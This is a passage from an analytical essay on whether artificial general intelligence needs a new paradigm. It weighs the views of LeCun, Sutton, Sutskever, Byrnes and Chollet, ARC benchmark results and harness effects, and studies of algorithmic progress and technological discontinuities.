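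It is also unclear how strongly LeCun now believes that language models cannot reach AGI. In June he said that building better ones could be one path, though "kind of a slow way". If that is right, AGI does not require a new paradigm, and his case is that a different one would get there sooner. How much his examples matter also depends on how AGI is defined. A system that could do most desk work but not load a dishwasher would fail his test but might meet Google DeepMind's standard of matching the median person on most cognitive tasks.

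Some systems that are neither language models nor JEPAs have also learned physical skills. Transformer reports that Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. It still makes strange mistakes, and it cannot write an article. It has had far more practice than a human learner needs and has acquired only one skill, so driving well is evidently not enough for general intelligence.

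That is the main difficulty with the view that a JEPA would be enough. Its published successes are in analysing video and moving objects on tables. LeCun hopes that such systems will plan, reason and "perhaps" reach human intelligence, and his supporters expect them to predict the consequences of launching a product or changing a law. Nobody has shown that an encoder trained on video of physical events can learn the abstractions this would take. When Assran and colleagues wanted V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, they connected it to a language model. Other researchers have added symbols, as in the neurosymbolic predictors of *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026). These combinations may work well, but they suggest that a general intelligence needs several components besides a good model of the physical world.

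## The argument that present systems learn in the wrong way

LeCun wants to change what AI systems predict, but V-JEPA 2 still learns from recordings of what others did, and then its weights stay fixed. Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes think this way of learning is the problem, for different reasons. Sutton objects that language models imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. Sutskever says they need far too many examples and generalise poorly from them. Byrnes points out that they stop learning once training ends, and argues that imitating people who keep learning cannot fix this.

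Fixing one of these faults would not necessarily fix the others. The program AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely from its own experience, but it needed millions of games. A system could also keep changing its weights for years and still need a thousand examples to learn what a person learns from one.

### Learning from experience

Sutton borrows John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and he thinks a system that only imitates has no goal. In the September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton answered that this is not a real goal, because predicting the tokens does not change them.

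His main argument concerns how a system can find out that it is wrong. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings the most reward over time, so an agent can check any belief about what to do, including one that people gave it. A language model learns what a person said in a given situation. When it talks to a user, nothing in the set-up defines the right thing to say. It can predict the user's reply if asked, but a surprising reply does not change its weights.

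Rewards often come late, and Sutton invented a standard way of dealing with this, called temporal-difference learning. The agent keeps a value function V, which estimates the total reward to expect from a situation s. After a step that brings reward r and leads to situation s′, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent, then captures a piece and revises this to 70 per cent. It has received no reward yet, so if γ is 1 the bracket equals 0.2. With α at 0.1, the program raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52 per cent. The same difference can reinforce the capturing move long before the game ends. Sutton thinks people who spend ten years building a company learn in a similar way, from signs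 that they have become more likely to succeed.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton turned these ideas into a research programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers are using up the human data that can still improve a strong system, and that such data cannot contain theorems or technologies nobody has thought of. The agents they propose would learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years, and would plan with a world model learned from that experience. These agents would act through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation.

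Silver and Sutton would also reward systems for the results of their actions. At present a human rater often judges an answer before anyone has tried it, so a model cannot discover a strategy that raters undervalue. Under their proposal, a health assistant's reward would depend on changes in the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a recipe would be judged by whether someone enjoyed the cake. A second network would select the signals relevant to the user's goal and adjust them when the user was dissatisfied.

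Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This is good evidence for learning from experience, though AlphaProof learned from human work first. Silver and Sutton also write that today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a powerful enough foundation. If so, their era of experience could be an evolution of the current paradigm.

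On his own, Sutton goes further, telling Patel that language models are the wrong place to start. He accepts that a system could in principle start with human knowledge and then learn from experience, but he expects the bitter lesson to apply again because researchers who take this approach get locked into the human knowledge. AlphaZero, for instance, became stronger than AlphaGo by learning without human games. In May 2026, Sutton still called large-scale pretraining a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

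Developers have since tried the combination Sutton advised against. They kept pretraining, spent much more on reinforcement learning, and built systems that prove new theorems. He would say that mathematics is a special case, because its rules are known in advance and finding a proof resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world responds. That is a fair reply, but it also applies to AlphaZero, his best evidence that a system should do without human data, because the rules of chess and Go are known in advance too.

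In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said the field has no examples of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. V-JEPA 2-AC does this on a small scale. Javed, Sutton's former student and his co-founder at Oak Lab, narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as "take a flight to Edmonton", and plan with them. V-JEPA 2-AC plans individual robot arm movements, so it is not a counterexample to the narrower claim.

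Sutton also argues that imitation plays little part in how animals learn. An adult can tell a child a word, but nobody shows the child how to move its tongue to say it, so the child has to discover that for itself. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. He thinks that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

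Most office work, however, draws heavily on what Sutton considers a thin layer of language and culture. A system that learned this layer by imitation might do most paid work even if it didn't match a squirrel in other respects.

### Learning from fewer examples

In *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Patel asked Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, which part of the present approach most needed rethinking. Sutskever said the fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

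Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, working through every known problem and technique, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers gather every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

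This would explain why a model can do brilliantly on hard tests and then fail at simple work, which puzzles him. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug, and it apologises and introduces a second one. When the user complains, it apologises again and brings back the first. He suspects that developers unintentionally design training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to pass, which would raise scores faster than general ability.

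One objection is that people have had far more training than it seems, because evolution has been shaping their brains for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, and thinks it may be why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently and reliably, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He infers that people have a better learning method.

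The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Mathematics is recent, but it may depend on older abilities such as handling language, imagining shapes and keeping track of quantities. People also learn to read quickly, using a visual system that evolved for other purposes. Sutskever himself mentions another possible complication, that neurons may do more computation than researchers think.

He concludes that AI is returning to an "age of research". He dates the last one from 2012 to 2020, followed by an age of scaling until about 2025, when companies preferred to enlarge a recipe they knew would work because it was a safer investment. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. Testing new ideas takes less computation than building final products. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no single experiment in the transformer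 paper used more than 64.

Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't explain them because of commercial secrecy, so nobody else can judge whether they would be sufficient. He has publicly described a different target from an AGI that already knows how to do every job. He points out that humans don't meet that definition, since they learn their jobs after they start. He would build something like a very able 15-year-old and send it out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

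### Learning after training ends

That plan requires a system whose abilities keep growing as it is used. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that training a model to imitate people won't produce one. He defines "real" continual learning as lasting changes to the weights that let a system gain new concepts, build further concepts on those, and work out things nobody has shown it. His examples are AlphaZero learning over a million games and a person learning over 20 years in a new career. He says no set of notes could turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert without the years in between.

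His argument uses a thought experiment:

1. A deep Q-network, a program that learns video games by trial and error, starts with random weights and gradually becomes good at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps.
2. A transformer watches the whole process and trains to predict the network's next move.
3. Engineers freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

The transformer may learn to play as the network did at various stages. But to keep improving as the network would, it would have to work out, with its own weights fixed, what millions of changes to the network's weights would do. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to do this is to run the learning algorithm itself, which is no longer imitation. An ideal imitator that could consider every computable program would succeed, because the learning algorithm is one of those programs, but a transformer has a much smaller range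 of hypotheses. It may be able to imitate a few steps of learning, and Byrnes cites work by von Oswald and colleagues (2022) that supports this.

Byrnes applies the point to people with an imaginary student called Joe. A language model might imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. Byrnes doubts that it could imitate the process that takes Joe from one to the other, at least in a way that would extend to Joe spending years developing an entirely new field.

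A second thought experiment is easier to test. Developers train a model on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then give it a stack of linear algebra textbooks as input. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve problems that go beyond the books. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, and within that pass information cannot return to an earlier layer. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks this chain is too long for one pass. He doesn't think writing notes would help, because on the next pass they would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbooks.

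A commenter on the post objected that each token a model writes feeds some of what its last layers computed back to its first layers. The commenter argued that a model could write itself an explanation of a matrix in whatever terms work best for it, then build on that explanation, and that reinforcement learning could reward explanations that later prove useful. Byrnes replied that textbooks already contain good explanations and that a model's notes only make the textbook longer.

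The commenter's argument seems stronger in principle. A textbook author writes for human students, whereas the model could write for itself and try again whenever an explanation failed. But this may be hopelessly inefficient in practice, and nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. It would be expensive, since the developers would have to remove much of physics, statistics and computer science from the data.

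As indirect evidence, Byrnes also notes that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, and that models do worst on unusual private software with many interconnected parts. Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have ruled out programming tasks that take an expert eight hours. Byrnes answered that someone who had already read billions of lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything. That may be true, but if he can attribute every success to prior knowledge, his theory is difficult to test except on tasks that are new to the model.

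He claims that real continual learning will come from a program with its own rules for changing weights, not from further imitation, and he expects that someone will eventually write one. He denies that his argument shows language models are stupid or cannot reach superintelligence.

### Chollet's definition and the ARC tasks

François Chollet, a software engineer who created the deep-learning library Keras, had been trying to test systems on new tasks for some years. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy any amount of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. In simplified form, his formula is

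intelligence = average over tasks of [w × GD / (P + E)].

The weight w reflects the level of skill reached and how much it matters. The other quantities depend on the length of the shortest program that would solve the task. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of that program still missing from the shortest program for the training examples. P is the share that the system's prior knowledge supplies. E measures the relevant information the system receives while learning. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and P is 0.3 for both, but E is 0.2 for one and 1.7 for the other. The denominator, P + E, is 0.5 for the first and 2 for the second, so the first counts as four times as intelligent on that task.

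Nobody can calculate this for a real system, since no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Chollet therefore built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles meant to keep prior knowledge and experience small and similar for everyone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, often three. A hidden rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. The rules draw on ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers helps little.

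ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, now runs three versions of the benchmark. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, because brute-force search had proved too effective on the first version. In 2020, a program that tried combinations of ready-made grid operations solved about 20 per cent of that version's hidden puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a route to it. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it uses.

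*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Anyone who accepts that definition and thinks AGI requires a new paradigm should expect present systems to stay well behind people on tasks like those in ARC-AGI-3.

### The scores since 2019

ARC Prize has published these results for general-purpose models. Costs are per puzzle for the first two tests and for the whole set of games for the third.

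| Test | Date | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, most computation | 87.5% | about $4,500 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | spring 2025 | o3 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | about $14 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
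| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 |

People set a high standard on all three. They are usually said to score 100 per cent, but the average person scores much lower on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. LeGris and colleagues found in 2024 that the average participant solved 64 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles, although nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one participant. On ARC-AGI-2 the average was about 60 per cent, and at least two people solved each puzzle that ARC Prize kept. The best systems therefore score well above the average person on both.

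For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and people could solve every game. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. At maximum effort, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. It now acknowledges that a frontier model that has understood a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person.

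People remain much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed. At those rates, the money spent on Astra's best run would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games.

### One model and two scores

Astra's two September scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the written notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long records to fit in the model's input.

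ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models, and says a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games under those conditions. With that harness, the score rose from 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, to 62.7 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared the 7.8 per cent with 99.9 per cent instead.

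At the same maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 98.6 per cent with the other, so most of its remaining failures came from losing track of its own work. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July, when keeping the reasoning and compressing the record tripled Sol's score. Later, Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16 to 99.95 per cent. That is a vendor's figure for its own product and needs an independent check.

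Astra's notes also bear on whether language models can form a model of an unfamiliar world. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a compact shorthand for each object's position, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote small programs for individual games, including one that predicted how guards would patrol a maze and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

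### Scaling or new ideas

Someone who expects scaling to work can read this history as a series of failed objections. Each time, critics named something that language models could not do, and the models soon did it. The first ARC test lasted about five years, the second less than one, and the third about six months. On this reading, there is little reason to expect the next barrier to last.

Chollet draws the opposite conclusion from at least part of it. In 2024 he launched ARC Prize, saying that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. When OpenAI's o3 solved most of ARC-AGI-1 that December, he called it a genuine breakthrough, but argued that no amount of extra computation would have got such results from GPT-4. He thought o3 had succeeded by searching through chains of thought when answering, which was the kind of new idea he had said was needed.

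Scores alone cannot settle this, because developers change several things at once. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI changed the training method and the amount of computation used for each answer, and it trained o3 on many of the public ARC puzzles. To separate the effects of method and computation, someone would have to test each training method with both amounts of computation. Companies rarely publish such comparisons.

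Even a complete experiment might not give a single figure for how much scaling contributed, because a new method and more computation may work mainly in combination. Suppose a model scores 5 per cent with the old method and little computation, 10 per cent with the old method and a lot, 20 per cent with the new method and little, and 75 per cent with the new method and a lot. If one adds the computation first, it appears to contribute 5 points and the method 65. If one adds the method first, it appears to contribute 15 points and the computation 55.

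The nearest thing to a controlled comparison supports Chollet on the first test. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was a much larger pretrained model that did not reason at length before answering, and it scored only about 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. The cost of solving a puzzle also fell from about $4,500 to 52 cents in fourteen months, which suggests better methods, since hardware alone cannot explain so large a drop in that time.

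The harness results are more controlled, since the model and the games stay the same and only the handling of the model's memory changes. They show that a modest engineering change can make a very large difference. But keeping a model's reasoning between moves, like lengthening its chains of thought, is a new idea within the paradigm, not a shift to another. Chollet was right that enlarging pretraining would not be enough, but so were those who thought the paradigm could evolve past the obstacle.

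The Standard score rose by 55 points between Sol and Astra, and OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training to show why. Sutskever's suspicion about tests applies here too, because a developer could have trained a model on thousands of imitations of ARC-AGI-3's public games. The scored games are not public, but a model that had practised on similar ones would have less to learn. Its P in Chollet's formula would be higher, so the same score would be evidence of less intelligence.

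Chollet has moved closer to the optimists. In 2025 he said he expected AGI in about five years, down from ten. In an analysis of Astra that he reviewed before publication, ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation. ARC Prize also says that Astra is not AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

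ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which counts against the charge that it is moving the goalposts. Chollet also proposed a standard in 2024 that does not depend on any one test. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now planning its next tests. If the best models do well on a new set from the first day, without special preparation, little of Chollet's case will remain.

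### Memory in place of learning

Astra played every game with fixed weights, so anything it learned about a game was in its notes or its stored reasoning. This refutes the strongest version of the complaint about frozen weights, that a model cannot learn anything new in use. For tasks as long as these games, memory was an adequate substitute for changing the weights.

Byrnes's claim is about learning over a much longer period. An ARC game requires a player to discover a handful of rules based on familiar ideas such as objects and movement. Linear algebra consists of many concepts, each of which makes sense only to someone who already understands the earlier ones. ARC-AGI-3 does not show whether notes would be enough for this kind of learning, and an ARC test of it would have to last for weeks.

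*What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that most chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone adds a memory. Adding a store of notes is easy, but the model also has to know what to record and when to consult it. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to do this by scoring them on later tasks they attempt using their own notes and penalising long notes, though its author had not tried the method.

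Changing a model's weights after each experience is difficult. Javed told Sequoia Capital that a model that updates itself on a single example damages much of what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The coding company Cursor avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch, but a customer who wants to teach the model something specific then has to share the update with everyone else.

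Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size (the α in the formula for temporal-difference learning) and have the network learn the step sizes as well as the weights. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would alter only the weights that ought to change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because a network loses its initial variety as it trains and then becomes worse at learning. Continual backprop, which he and his colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, adds units in this way. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk in which he set out his full design, combines learned step sizes with a procedure for creating new abstractions and planning with them.

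These methods would change how a network learns, so the design could reasonably be called a paradigm shift. Large pretrained networks might still have a place in it. Javed doubts that developers could add the new algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning, but he thinks they could use the algorithms to train a new language model. He and Sutton have yet to show that all the methods work together at that scale, and they hope to do so within a couple of years.

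Others are looking for ways to update existing models. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to a February 2026 method from Sakana AI that trains a second network to read a document and immediately produce a small set of changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes says this is not what he means by real continual learning. The method may store what a document says without enabling the model to build new concepts on top of it.

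Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that researchers keep measuring how smart agents are rather than how much they learn. A better test would give a system a long series of related tasks and check whether it does the hundredth better than it did the first, and whether it can still do the first.

How sample-efficient a model appears depends largely on whether its initial training is counted. In the 2026 games, Astra needed fewer actions than most people. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called it a step change in how efficiently a model learns to solve new environments. But the model had already trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Sutskever's complaint is about that earlier stage. He says a 15-year-old knows far less than a language model but understands what they know more deeply, and learned it from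 a tiny fraction of the data.

For AGI defined by paid work, the earlier stage may not matter much. A company would not care how much text a system had read if it could learn a new job in a day. The company would care whether the system still knew the job a year later and had become better at it. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that even AI research might not require new concepts on the scale of linear algebra, because so much can be done with existing ones. If so, good notes and occasional retraining could be enough for much work. They would be least likely to be enough for developing a new field, where the system could not rely on concepts from its training data.

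## Whether AI advances by large jumps or small steps

GPT-6 Astra's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from one important idea or from many small improvements, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which. Most past progress in AI is similarly hard to attribute. If a few ideas produced most of it, one more could change the field within a few years. If it came mostly from small refinements, AGI is more likely to come from accumulating them than from a single breakthrough.

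Past progress gives some idea of how much a single discovery tends to contribute, but it cannot settle whether AI will advance by large jumps or small steps, since a field can move in small steps for decades and then jump. The best measurements are for language models and use algorithmic efficiency, which is the reduction, due to better methods, in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

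### The rate of improvement since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. All the results measured how well a model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, an older collection. For each model the researchers knew the prediction error L, the number of parameters N, the amount of training text D and the publication date. They fitted an equation of the form

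L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β,

where N_eff and D_eff are the real N and D multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year. A later model counts as if it were larger, and had read more text, than it really had. The fit estimates by how much.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given error about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this improvement is equivalent to up to 22,000 times more computation, though they warn that they never directly observed a saving that large in their data. Developers increased the computation they used about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than better methods did.

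They also estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because compute savings multiply, it makes sense to compare them by their logarithms, so that a tenfold saving counts as half of a hundredfold one. By that measure the transformer supplied about 20 per cent of the total saving, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. If it had been the main source of improvement, progress might have slowed afterwards, but it did not clearly do so.

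These figures fit the view of Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who wrote in 2026 that efficiency gains came largely from many incremental changes that accumulate, and not from a few breakthroughs like the transformer. But this answer is partly built into the equation. In it, efficiency grows smoothly with the date, by the same factor for large and small models, and the transformer can cut the error only by a fixed proportion. If the transformer's advantage really grows with scale, that growth would appear in the equation as new improvements found over time. Ho and colleagues tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these fitted the data about as well.

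### Savings that grow with scale

Suppose an old method's error falls as C^(−0.04) and a new method's as C^(−0.05), where C is training computation, and that the two methods do equally well at some amount C₀. To match what the new method achieves with C, the old one needs

C_old = C₀ × (C/C₀)^(0.05/0.04) = C₀ × (C/C₀)^1.25.

The new method therefore reduces the computation needed by a factor of (C/C₀)^0.25. It saves nothing at C₀, but the factor is 10 at 10⁴ C₀ and 100 at 10⁸ C₀.

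A company that started at C₀ and increased its computation tenfold each year would see this saving grow by about 78 per cent a year. Someone who saw only the dates and the errors could easily mistake this one invention for a steady stream of them.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect by training models with old and new designs. The old design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, and that was a leading design for language models before the transformer. They compared it with a modern transformer and with a "retro" transformer from which they had removed four later refinements. All the models were tiny by current standards, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters.

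After subtracting the part of the error that no model can remove, they found that error fell as computation grew, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The move from LSTM to transformer raised the exponent considerably, while the refinements after 2017 hardly changed it. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times less to reach a lower level.

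Most of the smaller changes, such as a different activation function or a better way of encoding word order, each saved less than a factor of two. Because the effects overlapped, all the tested changes together, including the transformer, saved a factor of 7.9 in small models, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Estimates of progress that multiply published improvements together will therefore tend to be too high.

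Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² arithmetic operations. At that scale, they estimated a 3,360-fold total saving since the LSTM.

| Change | Saving | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |

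The middle row concerns how developers divide their computation between a larger network and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any increase in computation to enlarge the network. Two years later, DeepMind's work on the Chinchilla model showed that network size and the amount of text should grow together. This correction introduced no new architecture or learning method, but it had a larger effect than all the small refinements combined.

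On this account, one architectural change did more than everything else in a decade. This result is the strongest quantitative support for the idea that one discovery can transform the field, and it is hard to reconcile with DeepMind's statement about incremental changes.

### How secure the large estimate is

The study's weak point is its extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from a research institute that tracks AI trends, points out that the study projects its results across about five orders of magnitude of computation. Over that range, a small error in the exponents can greatly change the result. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total saving ranged from 485 to 35,860. A less careful way of varying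 the gap gave a range of 17 to 2.16 million. The two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain in these tests.

The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how best to scale transformers, but the study found very little work on scaling LSTMs. With as much tuning, the LSTM might have done better.

The new study estimates that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 77 at the scale used in 2017. An older result cited by Ho and colleagues partly supports this estimate. It found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less computation, though other methods had also improved in those three years. A saving of tens of times at the 2017 scale therefore seems fairly secure, while the figure of 352 for 2023 is a projection.

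Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their models on the same text, so their total leaves out any gain from better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress is an improvement in data. Epoch AI finds this plausible and compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, which is its newsletter's best guess, the later model would be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

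An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested the idea directly. The experimenters took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, while switching recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

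This experiment starts two years after the transformer appeared, so it doesn't measure how much the transformer contributed, but it does suggest how much progress happens between breakthroughs. The public recipes improved by about 24 per cent a year and the training text by about 51 per cent, mostly through better collection and filtering. These rates probably understate what frontier companies achieve, because the companies keep their best methods secret and some innovations help only in much larger models.

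The Dwarkesh Podcast article also warns against concluding that changes to the model hardly mattered. Many of them made larger training runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such a change may save no computation in a small test.

DeepMind's statement may therefore describe most years well and still be wrong about the whole period. Researchers usually make small improvements, but one year seems to have contributed more than all the others, partly because companies then spent billions of dollars exploiting that year's advances.

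A large gain does not require a paradigm shift, either. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, an evolution of the current paradigm, improved performance about as much as using ten times more pretraining computation would have, though these models also cost more to run.

### What another transformer would be worth

A breakthrough that only saves computation brings forward what scaling would have achieved later. If effective computation grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a 352-fold saving equals about two and a half years of growth. Another discovery of that size would be very valuable to the company that made it, but if scaling was going to produce AGI anyway, it would bring AGI forward by only a few years.

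If the necessity claim is true, the current paradigm could not reach AGI with any amount of computation, so the computation saved by a new paradigm would have no finite value. Gundlach and colleagues allow for this in their definitions, noting that the comparison doesn't work when the older method stops improving before it reaches the target. Their experiments can't show whether language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, because the experiments measure text prediction, at which both LSTMs and transformers keep getting better.

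Their figures also don't guarantee future gains. They consider a series of modern transformers that use mixture of experts, a refinement in which only part of the network works on each token. As developers add computation, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63 per cent trend may be predicting more benefits from the transformer, a 2017 discovery, when people who use transformers already have those benefits.

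### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. The research group chose 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each trend, it estimated the past rate of progress, then worked out how many years ahead of schedule each new record arrived.

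In the researchers' example, a measure rises by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the invention came 95 years early. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to call the jump "robust".

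AI Impacts found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, of which 39 were large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one large, robust jump. On average, these jumps supplied 14 per cent of the progress in a trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably less common in technology in general.

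Two of the case studies involved AI. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did accuracy in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the researchers could compare it with only two earlier years of competition results. Still, AlexNet became famous for its accuracy, and many people remember it as a revolution, so it is surprising that the jump did not stand out more.

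A new idea can also change the speed of progress without causing much of a jump at first. After the printing press, the time for book production to double fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until researchers found a new material in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards, although that discovery also caused a large jump. The transformer seems to have worked like the printing press, since its advantage was modest in small models and grew as companies scaled it up.

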